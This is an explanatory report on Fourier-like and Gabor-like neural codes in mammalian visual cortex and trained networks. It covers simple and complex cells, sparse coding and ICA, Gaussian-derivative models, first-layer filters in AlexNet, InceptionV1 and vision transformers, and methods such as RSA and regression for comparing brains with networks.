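# Fourier-like, ballistic and Gabor-like neural codes in mammalian brains and in trained networks

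## Describing a neural code and comparing two of them

A neural code is the relation between some quantity, such as the tilt of a line or an animal's position in a room, and the activity of the neurons that represent it. Most neural codes are messy, but a few recorded in mammalian brains follow a short mathematical formula, usually one built from waves. Similar formulas describe what happens inside some artificial neural networks trained on images, sound, navigation, movement or arithmetic. Some researchers take the recurrence of these formulas as evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks, or networks and brains, learn the same features from similar problems. Others attribute much of it to how people build, select and measure the networks.

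This report relies mainly on five cases. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to small striped patches that a Gabor function describes, and networks trained on photographs learn filters of much the same shape. The inner ear separates sound into frequency bands, and so do filters that networks learn from sound recordings. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, and some networks trained to track position have units with similar maps. Movement scientists call fast reaches ballistic because the brain prepares them in advance and corrects them little on the way. During these reaches, the joint activity of many neurons in the motor cortex rotates, and rotations also appear in networks trained to produce movement. Transformers, the kind of network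 behind current language models, can represent a number by its phases in several waves when they do addition.

### From single neurons to populations

Neurons signal by brief electrical pulses, and their activity is usually measured by firing rate, the number of pulses per second. The receptive field of a neuron is the pattern of input that drives it, such as a patch of light and dark in one part of an image. A tuning curve plots the neuron's activity against a single variable. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. Their classic example is neurons in the cat's visual cortex, whose firing follows a bell-shaped curve as an edge turns through different orientations. The firing rate of one such neuron is ambiguous. A neuron that fires most for vertical lines fires equally for a line tilted 20 degrees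 to the left and one tilted 20 degrees to the right, so telling them apart requires a second neuron with a different preferred orientation.

The state of a neural population is the list of its neurons' activities at one moment. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats this list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the stimulus changes, the point moves. If two neurons have sinusoidal tuning curves for the orientation of a line, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, the point travels around a circle as the line turns. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that with any other lag the circle flattens into an ellipse. With many neurons and sharply peaked tuning curves, the path bends through many dimensions.

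Nobody can picture a space with hundreds of axes, so researchers often reduce it by principal component analysis (PCA). The method finds the direction in which the cloud of points has the most spread, or variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their points lie on a line and one component captures all the variance. Real populations are less correlated than this, but *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, notes that across many brain areas and tasks a few components account for most of the variance in hundreds of neurons. In *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex*, the first two components of the averaged activity just before a reach accounted for 82% of the variance across 120 kinds of reach in one animal, and 89% across 132 in another. A component can account for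 much of the variance without being used by the rest of the brain.

An artificial neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a task. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers and signals travel only from input to output. A first-layer unit in an image network has a weight for each pixel of the patch it receives, so displaying its weights as an image shows its receptive field.

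In a recurrent network the units also receive their own earlier activity. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, write the rule as

$$\mathbf{h}_t = F(\mathbf{h}_{t-1}, \mathbf{x}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the population state at time step $t$, $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input at that step and $F$ is the function that training shapes. Because each state depends on the one before, the network has a memory. It can hold a value, add up a series of inputs or oscillate while its input stays constant, and these are the abilities that navigation and movement call for.

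### Waves, phases and the Gabor function

The wave in all these cases is a sinusoid, $A\cos(2\pi x/P - \varphi)$. The amplitude $A$ is its height, the period $P$ is the distance from one crest to the next, and the phase $\varphi$ is the angle that sets where the crests fall. The frequency, $1/P$, is the number of cycles per unit of distance or time. Fourier decomposition splits a signal into a sum of such waves. The signal in the table is the sum of two waves, and its six values repeat endlessly in both directions.

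| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of period 6, amplitude 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Wave of period 3, amplitude 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Signal (sum of the two waves) | 6 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Signal moved one place to the right | 1 | 6 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

To recover the wave of period 6 from the signal alone, we multiply the six values by a cosine of period 6 and height 1, add the products and divide by 3, half the number of positions. The result is 4, the wave's amplitude. The same calculation with a sine gives 0, so the wave has a crest exactly at position 0.

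When the signal moves one place, the cosine sum is 2 and the sine sum is 3.46. These are the two shorter sides of a right triangle whose long side, the amplitude, is still 4 and whose angle, the phase, is 60 degrees. The signal has moved by a sixth of this wave's period of 6, and 60 degrees is the same fraction of a full turn. For the wave of period 3, the amplitude stays at 2 and the phase moves by 120 degrees. In general, shifting the signal by $s$ places adds $2\pi s/P$ to the phase of a wave of period $P$ and leaves its amplitude unchanged.

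A Fourier-like code represents a quantity by its phases in a set of waves of different periods. In waves of periods 3 and 4, for example, the number 7 has phases of 120 degrees (a third of a turn) and 270 degrees (three quarters). Either phase alone is ambiguous, since 1, 4 and 7 all have the same phase in the wave of period 3, but the pair repeats only after 12 steps. Addition in this code is rotation. Adding 1 to a number, or moving one step across a room, turns the first phase by 120 degrees and the second by 90.

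A pure sinusoid runs on for ever, and so its frequency is exact but it has no location. A single sharp blip has an exact location, and its decomposition contains all frequencies in equal measure. The physicist Dennis Gabor proposed a compromise in 1946, with sounds such as sirens in mind, whose pitch changes as they go on. In one dimension the Gabor function is

$$g(x) = e^{-(x-x_0)^2/2\sigma^2}\,\cos\big(2\pi f (x-x_0) - \varphi\big)$$

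A Gabor function is the product of a Gaussian envelope, which is a bell curve centred at $x_0$ with width $\sigma$, and a sinusoid of frequency $f$. With a phase of 0, the function has a bright stripe in the middle and a dark one on either side. With a phase of 90 degrees, it is bright on one side of the centre and dark on the other, like an edge.

The decomposition of a Gabor function is a bell curve around the frequency $f$ with width $1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so a narrower envelope in space means a broader spread in frequency. For example, a filter for stripes of 2 cycles per degree of visual angle with an envelope half a degree wide has a frequency spread of about 0.3 cycles per degree, and it separates coarse stripes from fine ones well. If the envelope shrinks to a tenth of a degree, the spread grows to 1.6 cycles per degree, nearly as large as the frequency itself. The filter then marks a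 place precisely but hardly discriminates between stripe widths. This trade-off applies to every function, and none has a smaller product of the two widths than the Gabor function (strictly, its complex form, which combines the cosine and the sine).

### Tuning curves, geometry and mechanism

A claim that a network resembles a brain can refer to any of three levels of similarity. The two systems may have similar tuning curves, so that individual units respond like individual neurons. They may have similar population geometry, meaning similar distances between the population states for different inputs. Or they may share a mechanism, meaning the sequence of operations and the pattern of connections that produce the activity.

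Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a complete set of tuning curves determines every distance between population states. The tuning curves cannot be recovered from the distances alone, because rotating the whole cloud of points preserves every distance but makes each neuron's curve a mixture of the old ones. Such a rotation can remove bell-shaped tuning without changing the geometry. Inferring the geometry from tuning also requires the complete set of curves, so a handful of Gabor-like units in a layer of hundreds is weak evidence about the distances in that layer as a whole.

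Two neural codes can have the same tuning and geometry but different mechanisms. For example, suppose two devices track which way a robot faces in a room with one lamp. Each has 36 units, with preferred headings 10 degrees apart and identical bell-shaped tuning curves. The first device is a feedforward network that computes the heading from the lamp's position in a camera image. The second is a recurrent network that starts from the correct heading and adds up the robot's turns. As long as the lamp stays on and doesn't move, recordings of tuning curves can't distinguish the devices. If the lamp is switched off, the first device loses the heading, while the second keeps tracking it with errors that slowly build up. Moving the lamp a quarter of the way around the room changes only the first device's estimate.

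Trained networks diverge in similar ways without being designed to. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that produce the same rhythms from the same inputs but have different internal structures, which depend partly on their random starting weights.

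Networks can also share a dynamical mechanism even when the geometry of their states differs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks, of four architectures, on each of several tasks. One task was to remember the latest value, either +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. The networks solved it with eight stable fixed points (states that the update rule leaves unchanged), one for each combination of the three values. The layout of the fixed points and the routes between them was much the same in all four architectures, but the geometry of the states differed systematically, so a comparison of distances separated the architectures.

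Two systems can perform the same task with different neural codes. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register, an example taken from the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Two registers can both add correctly even if one works in decimal and the other in binary, or one uses gears and the other silicon.

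### Scoring the match

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) opens with the difficulty of pairing model units with recording channels, since nothing labels a network unit as the counterpart of a particular neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the pairing by comparing distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe three steps. The researcher first records the brain's activity pattern for each stimulus. The researcher then calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, often as one minus their correlation, and enters it in a table with the stimuli along both sides. Finally, the researcher makes the same table for the network and correlates the two. Suppose that in the brain two faces are 0.2 apart and a house is 0.9 and 0.8 from them, while the network's distances for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The order of the distances is the same, so their rank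 correlation is a perfect 1. Three pairs are too few to support a conclusion, but a hundred images give 4,950 pairs.

Linear regression attempts the pairing and lets each neuron correspond to a blend of units. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, while the animals viewed 5,760 images. For each site they looked for the weighted sum of network units, which they call a "synthetic neuron", that best reproduced its responses to some of the images. They then tested the prediction on images outside the fit, and corrected the score for the part of a site's activity that varies from trial to trial even when the image is the same. The median site reached 48.5% of the explainable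 variance. A network with many units can fit accidents of the data, and one common safeguard is ridge regression, which *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) uses to choose the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Here $X$ holds the activity of the network's units for each image, $Y$ holds the brain activity, and a larger $\lambda$ penalises large weights more heavily.

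*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) contrasts regression, which fits weights, with conventional RSA, which compares geometries as they are. Because of this difference, the two scores can disagree about the same pair of systems. Suppose a brain's population state moves around a circle and a network's state moves around an ellipse. Ordinary regression stretches the ellipse into a circle and gives a perfect score, while RSA gives a lower score because the distances differ. Yamins and colleagues combined the methods. They computed the table of distances from the synthetic neurons and found it almost as similar to the real one as noise in the recordings allowed. That is a good result for the fitted model, but the regression had already reshaped the network's space before they compared the distances.

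High scores are least informative about mechanism. In the lit room, the lamp-guided device and the turn-counting device would match perfectly on both measures, and telling them apart required changing the room. The converse failure also occurs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows analytically that in some linear networks neither score reliably tracks the function the network computes.

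## Gabor-like receptive fields in the primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) receives signals from the retina through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Cells in the retina and the relay have round receptive fields, in which the centre and surround have opposite effects. In an "on-centre" cell, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surround lowers it, so uniform light across the whole field has little effect. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel investigated the next stage of processing by recording from single cells in the V1 of anaesthetised cats while projecting small spots of light onto the retina.

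Hubel and Wiesel showed spots to cells in the visual cortex for about a month and got almost no response. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that three or four hours into an unusually stable recording, a cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line fell within a narrow range of orientations. They worried for months that this was an optical artefact. Hubel thinks that finding several neighbouring cells with different preferred orientations would have convinced anyone it was not, since a flaw in the optics should have favoured the same orientation in all of them.

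### Simple and complex cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 303 cortical cells as 233 simple and 70 complex. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add within a region and cancel between opposing regions, and a map made with small spots of light predicts the response to other shapes. The regions lie side by side with straight, parallel borders. Some fields have a narrow strip flanked on both sides by opposing regions, and others have only two regions and respond best to an edge. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from the preferred orientation usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it, and diffuse light had almost no effect.

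The count of 233 simple cells is somewhat uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and were less sure of their receptive-field regions than of those in the rest. They acknowledged that some of the 117 might have proved complex on closer study.

Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond to a suitable line almost anywhere in their field. One complex cell responded to vertical edges across about 16 degrees of visual angle. Responses to spots did not predict this, because spots either evoked nothing or produced mixed responses throughout the field.

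Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for both simple and complex cells. In their scheme, a simple cell receives excitation from on-centre relay cells whose receptive fields have centres along a line, so a bar of light on that line drives all the relay cells at once. A complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly shifted positions, so a line of that orientation anywhere in their combined area drives some of them. They called the scheme tentative, and almost twenty years later Hubel still described the exact connections behind orientation selectivity as unknown.

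### The two-dimensional Gabor function

Like a unit in an artificial network, a simple cell roughly computes a weighted sum of its input, here the light in its field. The usual formula for the weights extends the one-dimensional Gabor function to an image. For a field centred at the origin, the weight at the point $(x, y)$ is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}-\varphi\right)$$

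$$u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad v = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The last two equations rotate the axes by the angle $\theta$, so that $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ runs along them. This angle sets the preferred orientation. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the period of the stripes, and the phase $\varphi$ sets their position within the envelope, as in one dimension. The envelope has width $\sigma$ across the stripes and length $\sigma/\gamma$ along them, so with an aspect ratio $\gamma$ of 0.5 the field is twice as long as it is wide.

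Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, describe the energy model of complex cells, which squares and adds the outputs of Gabor filters that share an orientation and wavelength but differ in phase. If the stripes of a grating have phase $\psi$, two filters a quarter of a cycle apart give outputs proportional to $\cos\psi$ and $\sin\psi$. Because $\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi = 1$, the summed response does not depend on where the stripes fall or on whether a bar is bright or dark. Firing rates cannot go below zero, so a circuit of real neurons would need at least four simple cells, with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, to do the same.

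John Daugman gave a theoretical reason in 1985 why a visual system might use such filters. Every grating corresponds to a point in a plane of frequencies, where the distance from the origin is the number of stripes per degree and the direction is their orientation. With $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ as the widths of a filter in space and $\Delta f_x$ and $\Delta f_y$ as its widths in the frequency plane, all filters obey

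$$\Delta x\,\Delta y\,\Delta f_x\,\Delta f_y \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16\pi^2}$$

The widths here are standard deviations of the squared filter and of its squared spectrum. Each dimension contributes a factor of $1/4\pi$ to the limit. As in one dimension, the complex Gabor function reaches the limit at any length, width or frequency, if the axes run along and across its stripes.

The limit allows different trade-offs between precision in orientation and in position. For example, a filter for 2 cycles per degree whose envelope is half a degree wide along the stripes has an orientation spread of about 9 degrees. Doubling that length narrows the spread to about 4.6 degrees but halves the precision with which the filter locates the end of a line. Daugman interpreted the variety of shapes among cortical fields as a division of labour, with different fields making different trade-offs. His limit applies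 to all images, including random noise, so it doesn't explain why the filters should suit the scenes that animals see.

### Fitting the function to recorded cells

Kulikowski, Marčelja and Bishop, in *Theory of spatial position and spatial frequency relations in the receptive fields*, found that one-dimensional Gabor functions agreed well with their measurements of simple cells along the preferred direction of motion. Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested the two-dimensional version in cats in 1987, using two separate measurements. The first mapped each receptive field in space. For the second, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, recorded the responses of 36 simple cells to drifting gratings, drawing the spatial frequency and orientation in random order from a 16 by 16 grid.

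Jones and Palmer fitted a Gabor function to each simple cell's spatial map and reported that the remaining error was statistically indistinguishable from noise. The grating data did not allow such a strict test, but the errors were also small and showed no pattern. Most parameters estimated from the gratings correlated strongly with the same parameters estimated from the maps. This agreement is better evidence for the Gabor model than the fits alone, because a function with several free parameters can fit one noisy map quite easily. The agreement also supports the assumption that these cells sum light linearly.

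Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaques in 2002 and again found that Gabor functions fitted well, but the fitted parameters covered only part of the possible range. The ratio $\sigma/\lambda$ gives the width of the envelope in units of the wavelength. At 0.5, the envelope still has 61% of its full height half a wavelength from the centre, where the neighbouring stripe lies, and the field is visibly striped. At 0.2, only 4% is left there, and the field is a blob with faint flanks. Many of Ringach's cells were blobs of this kind, broadly tuned for orientation and responsive to very coarse patterns, and even the striped ones had few stripes. The phases clustered around the symmetric arrangement, with a stripe in the middle, and the antisymmetric one, with a border in the middle.

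A good Gabor fit only weakly constrains a theory of V1, since the formula can describe shapes from a round blob to a long train of ripples. Ringach's measurements matter because a theory should also predict which of these shapes occur in the cortex.

### Learning the filters from photographs

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, argued that the efficiency of a code depends on the images it encodes. Pictures of trees, rocks and bushes contain smooth areas broken by edges, so at any moment most small oriented filters respond weakly and a few respond strongly. He concluded that the tuning of simple cells suits natural images, because a subset of the cells can carry most of the information. Field chose the filters in advance, but in 1996 he and Bruno Olshausen asked whether a learning procedure would arrive at such filters by itself.

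Olshausen and Field called their procedure sparse coding. It describes each image patch as a sum of learned features, with as few of them active as possible. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) presents the idea as an attempt to explain why V1 receptive fields look the way they do, based on the brain's need to represent the world with as few spikes as it can. Olshausen and Field used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from natural scenes. They filtered the photographs first because coarse patterns in natural images have far more contrast than fine ones and would otherwise dominate the reconstruction error.

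The procedure looks for 192 features $b_i$, each an image of the same size as the patch, and for a coefficient $a_i$ that states how strongly feature $i$ is present in a patch $I$. It minimises the cost

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,b_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum of features. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for $S$, including the absolute value $|a|$ and $\log(1+a^2)$. The penalty favors activity concentrated in a few units. For example, one unit at strength 2 and four units at strength 1 have the same sum of squared strengths, 4, but with the absolute value the penalty is 2 for the single unit and 4 for the group.

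Learning starts from random features and alternates between two optimisations. With the features fixed, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise $E$ for each patch. It then fixes the coefficients and changes each feature by a small amount,

$$\Delta b_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the step size and the brackets denote an average over many patches. A feature thus moves towards whatever the reconstruction lacked when that feature was active. The algorithm also regulates the overall size of the features, since it could otherwise evade the penalty by making features huge and coefficients tiny.

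After thousands of these updates, nearly all the features were small, oriented stripe patterns at various positions and scales. They resembled Gabor functions, although the procedure used neither the Gabor formula nor any brain recordings. The sparsity penalty was essential. Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, also finds features that reconstruct the image patches with little error, but these features are wave patterns that extend over the whole patch.

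A unit's feature can differ from its receptive field. The feature is what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, and the receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it. They can differ because the units compete, so if one unit's feature already accounts for an edge, units with similar features stay inactive. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the receptive fields with spots, as a physiologist would, and obtained similar oriented shapes. The units resemble simple cells in their tuning, but Hubel and Wiesel's scheme produces the same kind of tuning without competition, from relay cells arranged in a row.

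Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached similar filters in 1997 by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for outputs that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. They used patches of 12 by 12 pixels, so a patch is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of 144 numbers, and learned exactly 144 filters $\mathbf{w}_i$. With $p$ as the assumed distribution of each output, the method can be written as maximising

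$$\Big\langle \log|\det W| + \sum_i \log p(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\Big\rangle$$

where the filters are the rows of the matrix $W$. If $p$ has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, the second term rewards outputs that are mostly near zero and occasionally large. The determinant stops the filters from shrinking to nothing or becoming copies of one another. Because there are as many filters as pixels, the patch can be recovered exactly from the outputs and no reconstruction error appears in the formula. Each output is also a plain weighted sum, with none of the competition in sparse coding. If we remove the error from sparse coding by using as many features as pixels and reconstructing perfectly, the two methods solve the same problem, with $-\log p$ as the penalty. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for either one than two unrelated derivations would be.

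### Too many stripes

Ringach compared the receptive fields of his macaque cells with the filters learned by both methods. The filters had more stripes, and neither method produced the blob-shaped fields that were common in the macaques.

In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer changed the penalty. The absolute-value penalty is the same for one unit at strength 4 as for four units at strength 1, so it does not favor the single unit. Rehn and Sommer penalized every active unit equally, regardless of its strength, which makes the penalty for the group four times as large. With few units active at once, their model learned blobs as well as elongated, striped fields, in proportions much closer to Ringach's data. In 2011 Joel Zylberberg and colleagues obtained a similar mixture in a network of spiking units, where each connection changed according to signals available at that connection. This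 removed a common objection to sparse coding as a theory of the brain, that the reconstruction error of the whole patch is not available at a synapse.

The features that sparse coding learns also depend on the number of units, according to earlier work summarised in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021). They are mostly Gabor-like when there are no more units than pixels, but also include round centre-surround fields, corners, curves and crosses when there are many more. The second case is more realistic, because V1 has far more cells than the thalamic relay that supplies its input.

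These results support sparse coding as a theory of V1, but they make it a weaker argument for the Gabor function in particular. Sparse coding produces localised, oriented features under many settings. The number of stripes in those features, and whether blobs and corners also appear, depend on the penalty and the number of units. The models that match the macaque data also came after the data, when their designers already knew which shapes they had to explain.

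### Gaussian derivatives as a rival formula

Most of Ringach's fields have so few stripes that functions other than the Gabor can also describe them. The main alternative is the derivative of a Gaussian. The first derivative has one positive and one negative lobe, like a field that responds to an edge. The second derivative has a central lobe with a lobe of opposite sign on either side. In two dimensions, the function is a Gaussian derivative across the preferred orientation and a plain Gaussian along it. Mély and Serre note that these functions also fit cortical receptive fields very well.

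The two formulas differ in their response to an evenly lit screen. The positive and negative parts of a Gaussian derivative cancel exactly. For a Gabor function with a phase of 0, the weights sum to a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2(\sigma/\lambda)^2}$ of the sum of the envelope alone. That is 0.7% when $\sigma/\lambda$ is 0.5, but 45% when it is 0.2. A blob-like Gabor filter should thus respond to diffuse light, which Hubel and Wiesel found to be nearly useless for driving cells in the cat. The cat result doesn't settle which formula is better for macaques, because Ringach found many macaque cells that respond to very coarse patterns and whose positive and negative regions therefore do not balance.

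*On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (Lindeberg, 2025) derives its version of the Gaussian-derivative model from the geometry of viewing. When an object moves twice as far away, its image shrinks by half. The model requires another filter in the family, half as wide, to give the matching response to the new image. The same should hold when the viewing direction changes, when object and observer move relative to each other, and when an event happens faster or slower. To cover all these changes, the receptive fields of simple cells would have to vary in seven parameters, including size, orientation, elongation, preferred speed and duration.

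A complete family of Gabor functions, with all widths, lengths and frequencies, can also match a shrunken or rotated image. Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives differ when the visual system computes coarse filters by smoothing the output of fine ones. Smoothing a Gaussian derivative with another Gaussian gives the same shape at a larger size. Smoothing a Gabor function until its envelope is twice as wide reduces its frequency to a quarter, whereas simply enlarging it would halve the frequency, so the smoothed function has half as many stripes. Because Gaussian derivatives keep their shape, Lindeberg suggests that V1 might hold only the finest filters and that later stages might compute the coarser ones.

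He claims only partial support for the predicted variety of shapes and proposes new recordings to test the prediction. The choice between the formulas makes little difference for most existing data, because the higher the derivative, the more it resembles a Gabor function, and the low derivatives are hard to tell from Gabor functions with two or three stripes when the map contains noise.

### Neurons that prefer other patterns

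Neither formula covers every cell in V1. Hubel estimated that perhaps 10 to 20% of the cells respond less when a line extends beyond a certain length, which a single linear filter of either kind cannot reproduce. More recent recordings in awake macaques suggest a wider range of exceptions. Wu and colleagues analysed fluorescent calcium recordings from about 2,100 neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two animals. The animals viewed up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, of which 1,600 were bars and gratings and 7,900 were corners, curves, crosses and combinations of these. In the original analysis, a large proportion of the neurons were highly selective for particular complex patterns.

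With such a collection, a neuron that responded equally to all patterns would still appear to prefer a complex one five times in six by chance. The comparison of models is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues gave otherwise similar networks a fixed first layer of either Gabor functions or the more varied features that sparse coding learns from natural scenes. The two sets of filters covered much the same range of spatial frequencies. The varied features predicted the neurons' responses better, and their advantage was larger for neurons that the earlier study had classed as selective for complex patterns. This result is evidence against describing such a neuron with a Gabor function, but its inputs may still be Gabor-like, because a further layer could combine Gabor filters into a corner detector.

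Receptive fields in mouse V1 depart further from the Gabor model. Edgar Walker and colleagues (2019) recorded the responses of thousands of V1 neurons to natural images and trained a deep network to predict them. For individual neurons, they then adjusted the pixels of an image to maximize the network's predicted response. Many of the resulting images contained corners and irregular patches that a Gabor function cannot describe. When the same mice viewed these images, the neurons responded more strongly than they did to control images, so the irregular shapes were not just artifacts of the network.

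In 2024, Jiakun Fu and colleagues compared mice and macaques directly. When they tested mouse neurons with small patches of drifting grating, the preferred orientation could differ by as much as 90 degrees between parts of a neuron's receptive field, whereas a Gabor function has a single orientation. The effect appeared in electrical recordings as well as in calcium imaging, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the sensor. The same kind of image synthesis gave mostly Gabor-like patterns for macaque V1 neurons. The researchers suggested that mice extract complex features at an earlier stage than primates, which may be faster but less general. If they are right, Gabor-like tuning is typical of V1 in cats and monkeys but much less typical of mammals as a whole.

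*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) still describes Gabor functions as a good model of V1 neurons. The team modelled each of 438 macaque neurons with a "digital twin", a network trained to predict that neuron's responses. For each neuron, they selected the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest from a set of 1.2 million. A language model summarised what each group had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. The summaries for V1 mentioned oriented edges and spatial frequency. Pictures made from them raised the predicted responses of more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for randomly chosen images. All these responses were predicted by the twins, without new recordings, and a phrase such as "oriented edge" fits a Gaussian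 derivative as well as a Gabor function.

This is compatible with what Wu and colleagues found, because a neuron's preferred image does not determine its response to every other image. A linear Gabor filter would respond least to the photographic negative of its preferred pattern, which is as easy to describe in words as the pattern itself. Yet the verbal summaries of what suppresses a neuron pushed only 56% of the V1 neurons below the 5th percentile. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may lack words for the relevant features. Inhibition from neighbouring neurons with other preferences, which the Gabor formula leaves out, could also contribute.

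## Gabor-like filters in trained vision networks

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network, now called AlexNet, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. It won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which started as random numbers. After training, many of them were striped patches with a single orientation that faded towards the edge, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Most of the rest were blobs of colour or borders between two colours.

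AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it slides each filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Krizhevsky and his colleagues split the network between two graphics processors. In every run, whatever the starting weights, the filters on one processor became mostly striped and colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. The only training signal was whether the network named the right category.

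Two years later Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested how much such filters depend on the task. They trained a network on half of the 1,000 categories, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Freezing the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, while freezing later ones reduced it progressively more. The team also wrote that Gabor filters and colour blobs are so common that any other first layer makes people suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. This suspicion probably makes the pattern look more regular than it is, since researchers are more likely to fix an unusual first layer than to publish it.

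In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues examined the first five layers of InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, and sorted their 1,056 units into families by hand. About 44% of the units in the first layer were Gabor filters, and about 42% detected contrasts between colours. The Gabor filters were messier than those in other networks, perhaps because the error signal reached the early layers only weakly during training.

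Most of these Gabor filters had a partner with the opposite sign. A unit in this network cannot have a negative output, so a single filter does not respond to an edge whose bright and dark sides are swapped. In the second layer, about 14% of the units combined both partners, along with other filters of similar orientation, and responded to an edge whichever side was bright. Olah and colleagues called them complex Gabor units, after complex cells. The energy model also needs opposite phases when it is built from real firing rates, because those cannot be negative either. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units responded most strongly to a single long line, and a few combined short Gabor segments into corners and tiny curves.

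The percentages above count individual units in InceptionV1, so they may miss features that a layer spreads over several units. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a descendant of sparse coding, to the same early layers. The method describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set, and it found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered.

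### Patch embeddings in vision transformers

The standard vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies the 768 colour values of each square by a learned matrix to produce a list of numbers called the square's patch embedding. Each row of the matrix is a filter, which the network applies once per square instead of sliding it across the image.

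Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the principal components of these filters. The leading components were simple patterns of brightness, colour and stripes, which they described as plausible building blocks for the fine structure of a patch. These components are weaker evidence for Gabor functions than AlexNet's filters are. Principal components of natural images are waves that fill the patch, and a set of filters that captures the same variance will have similar components even if none of the filters looks like a wave or a Gabor function.

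There is also less reason to expect individual Gabor filters in a vision transformer's patch embedding. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each filter's output separately, so it matters which pattern each unit detects. A transformer's patch embedding feeds into further weighted sums. If we rotate the whole embedding space and apply the inverse rotation to the next weights, the network's outputs change only slightly, because of its normalisation steps. The rotation changes the tuning of single units but preserves the geometry, so a vision transformer could share the geometry of a Gabor code without having any Gabor-like units.

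### How a classifier learns the filters

Sparse coding needed a penalty on activity to produce localised, striped filters. AlexNet learned similar filters without one, and the usual explanation combines the statistics of photographs, the network's architecture and the way gradient descent updates its weights.

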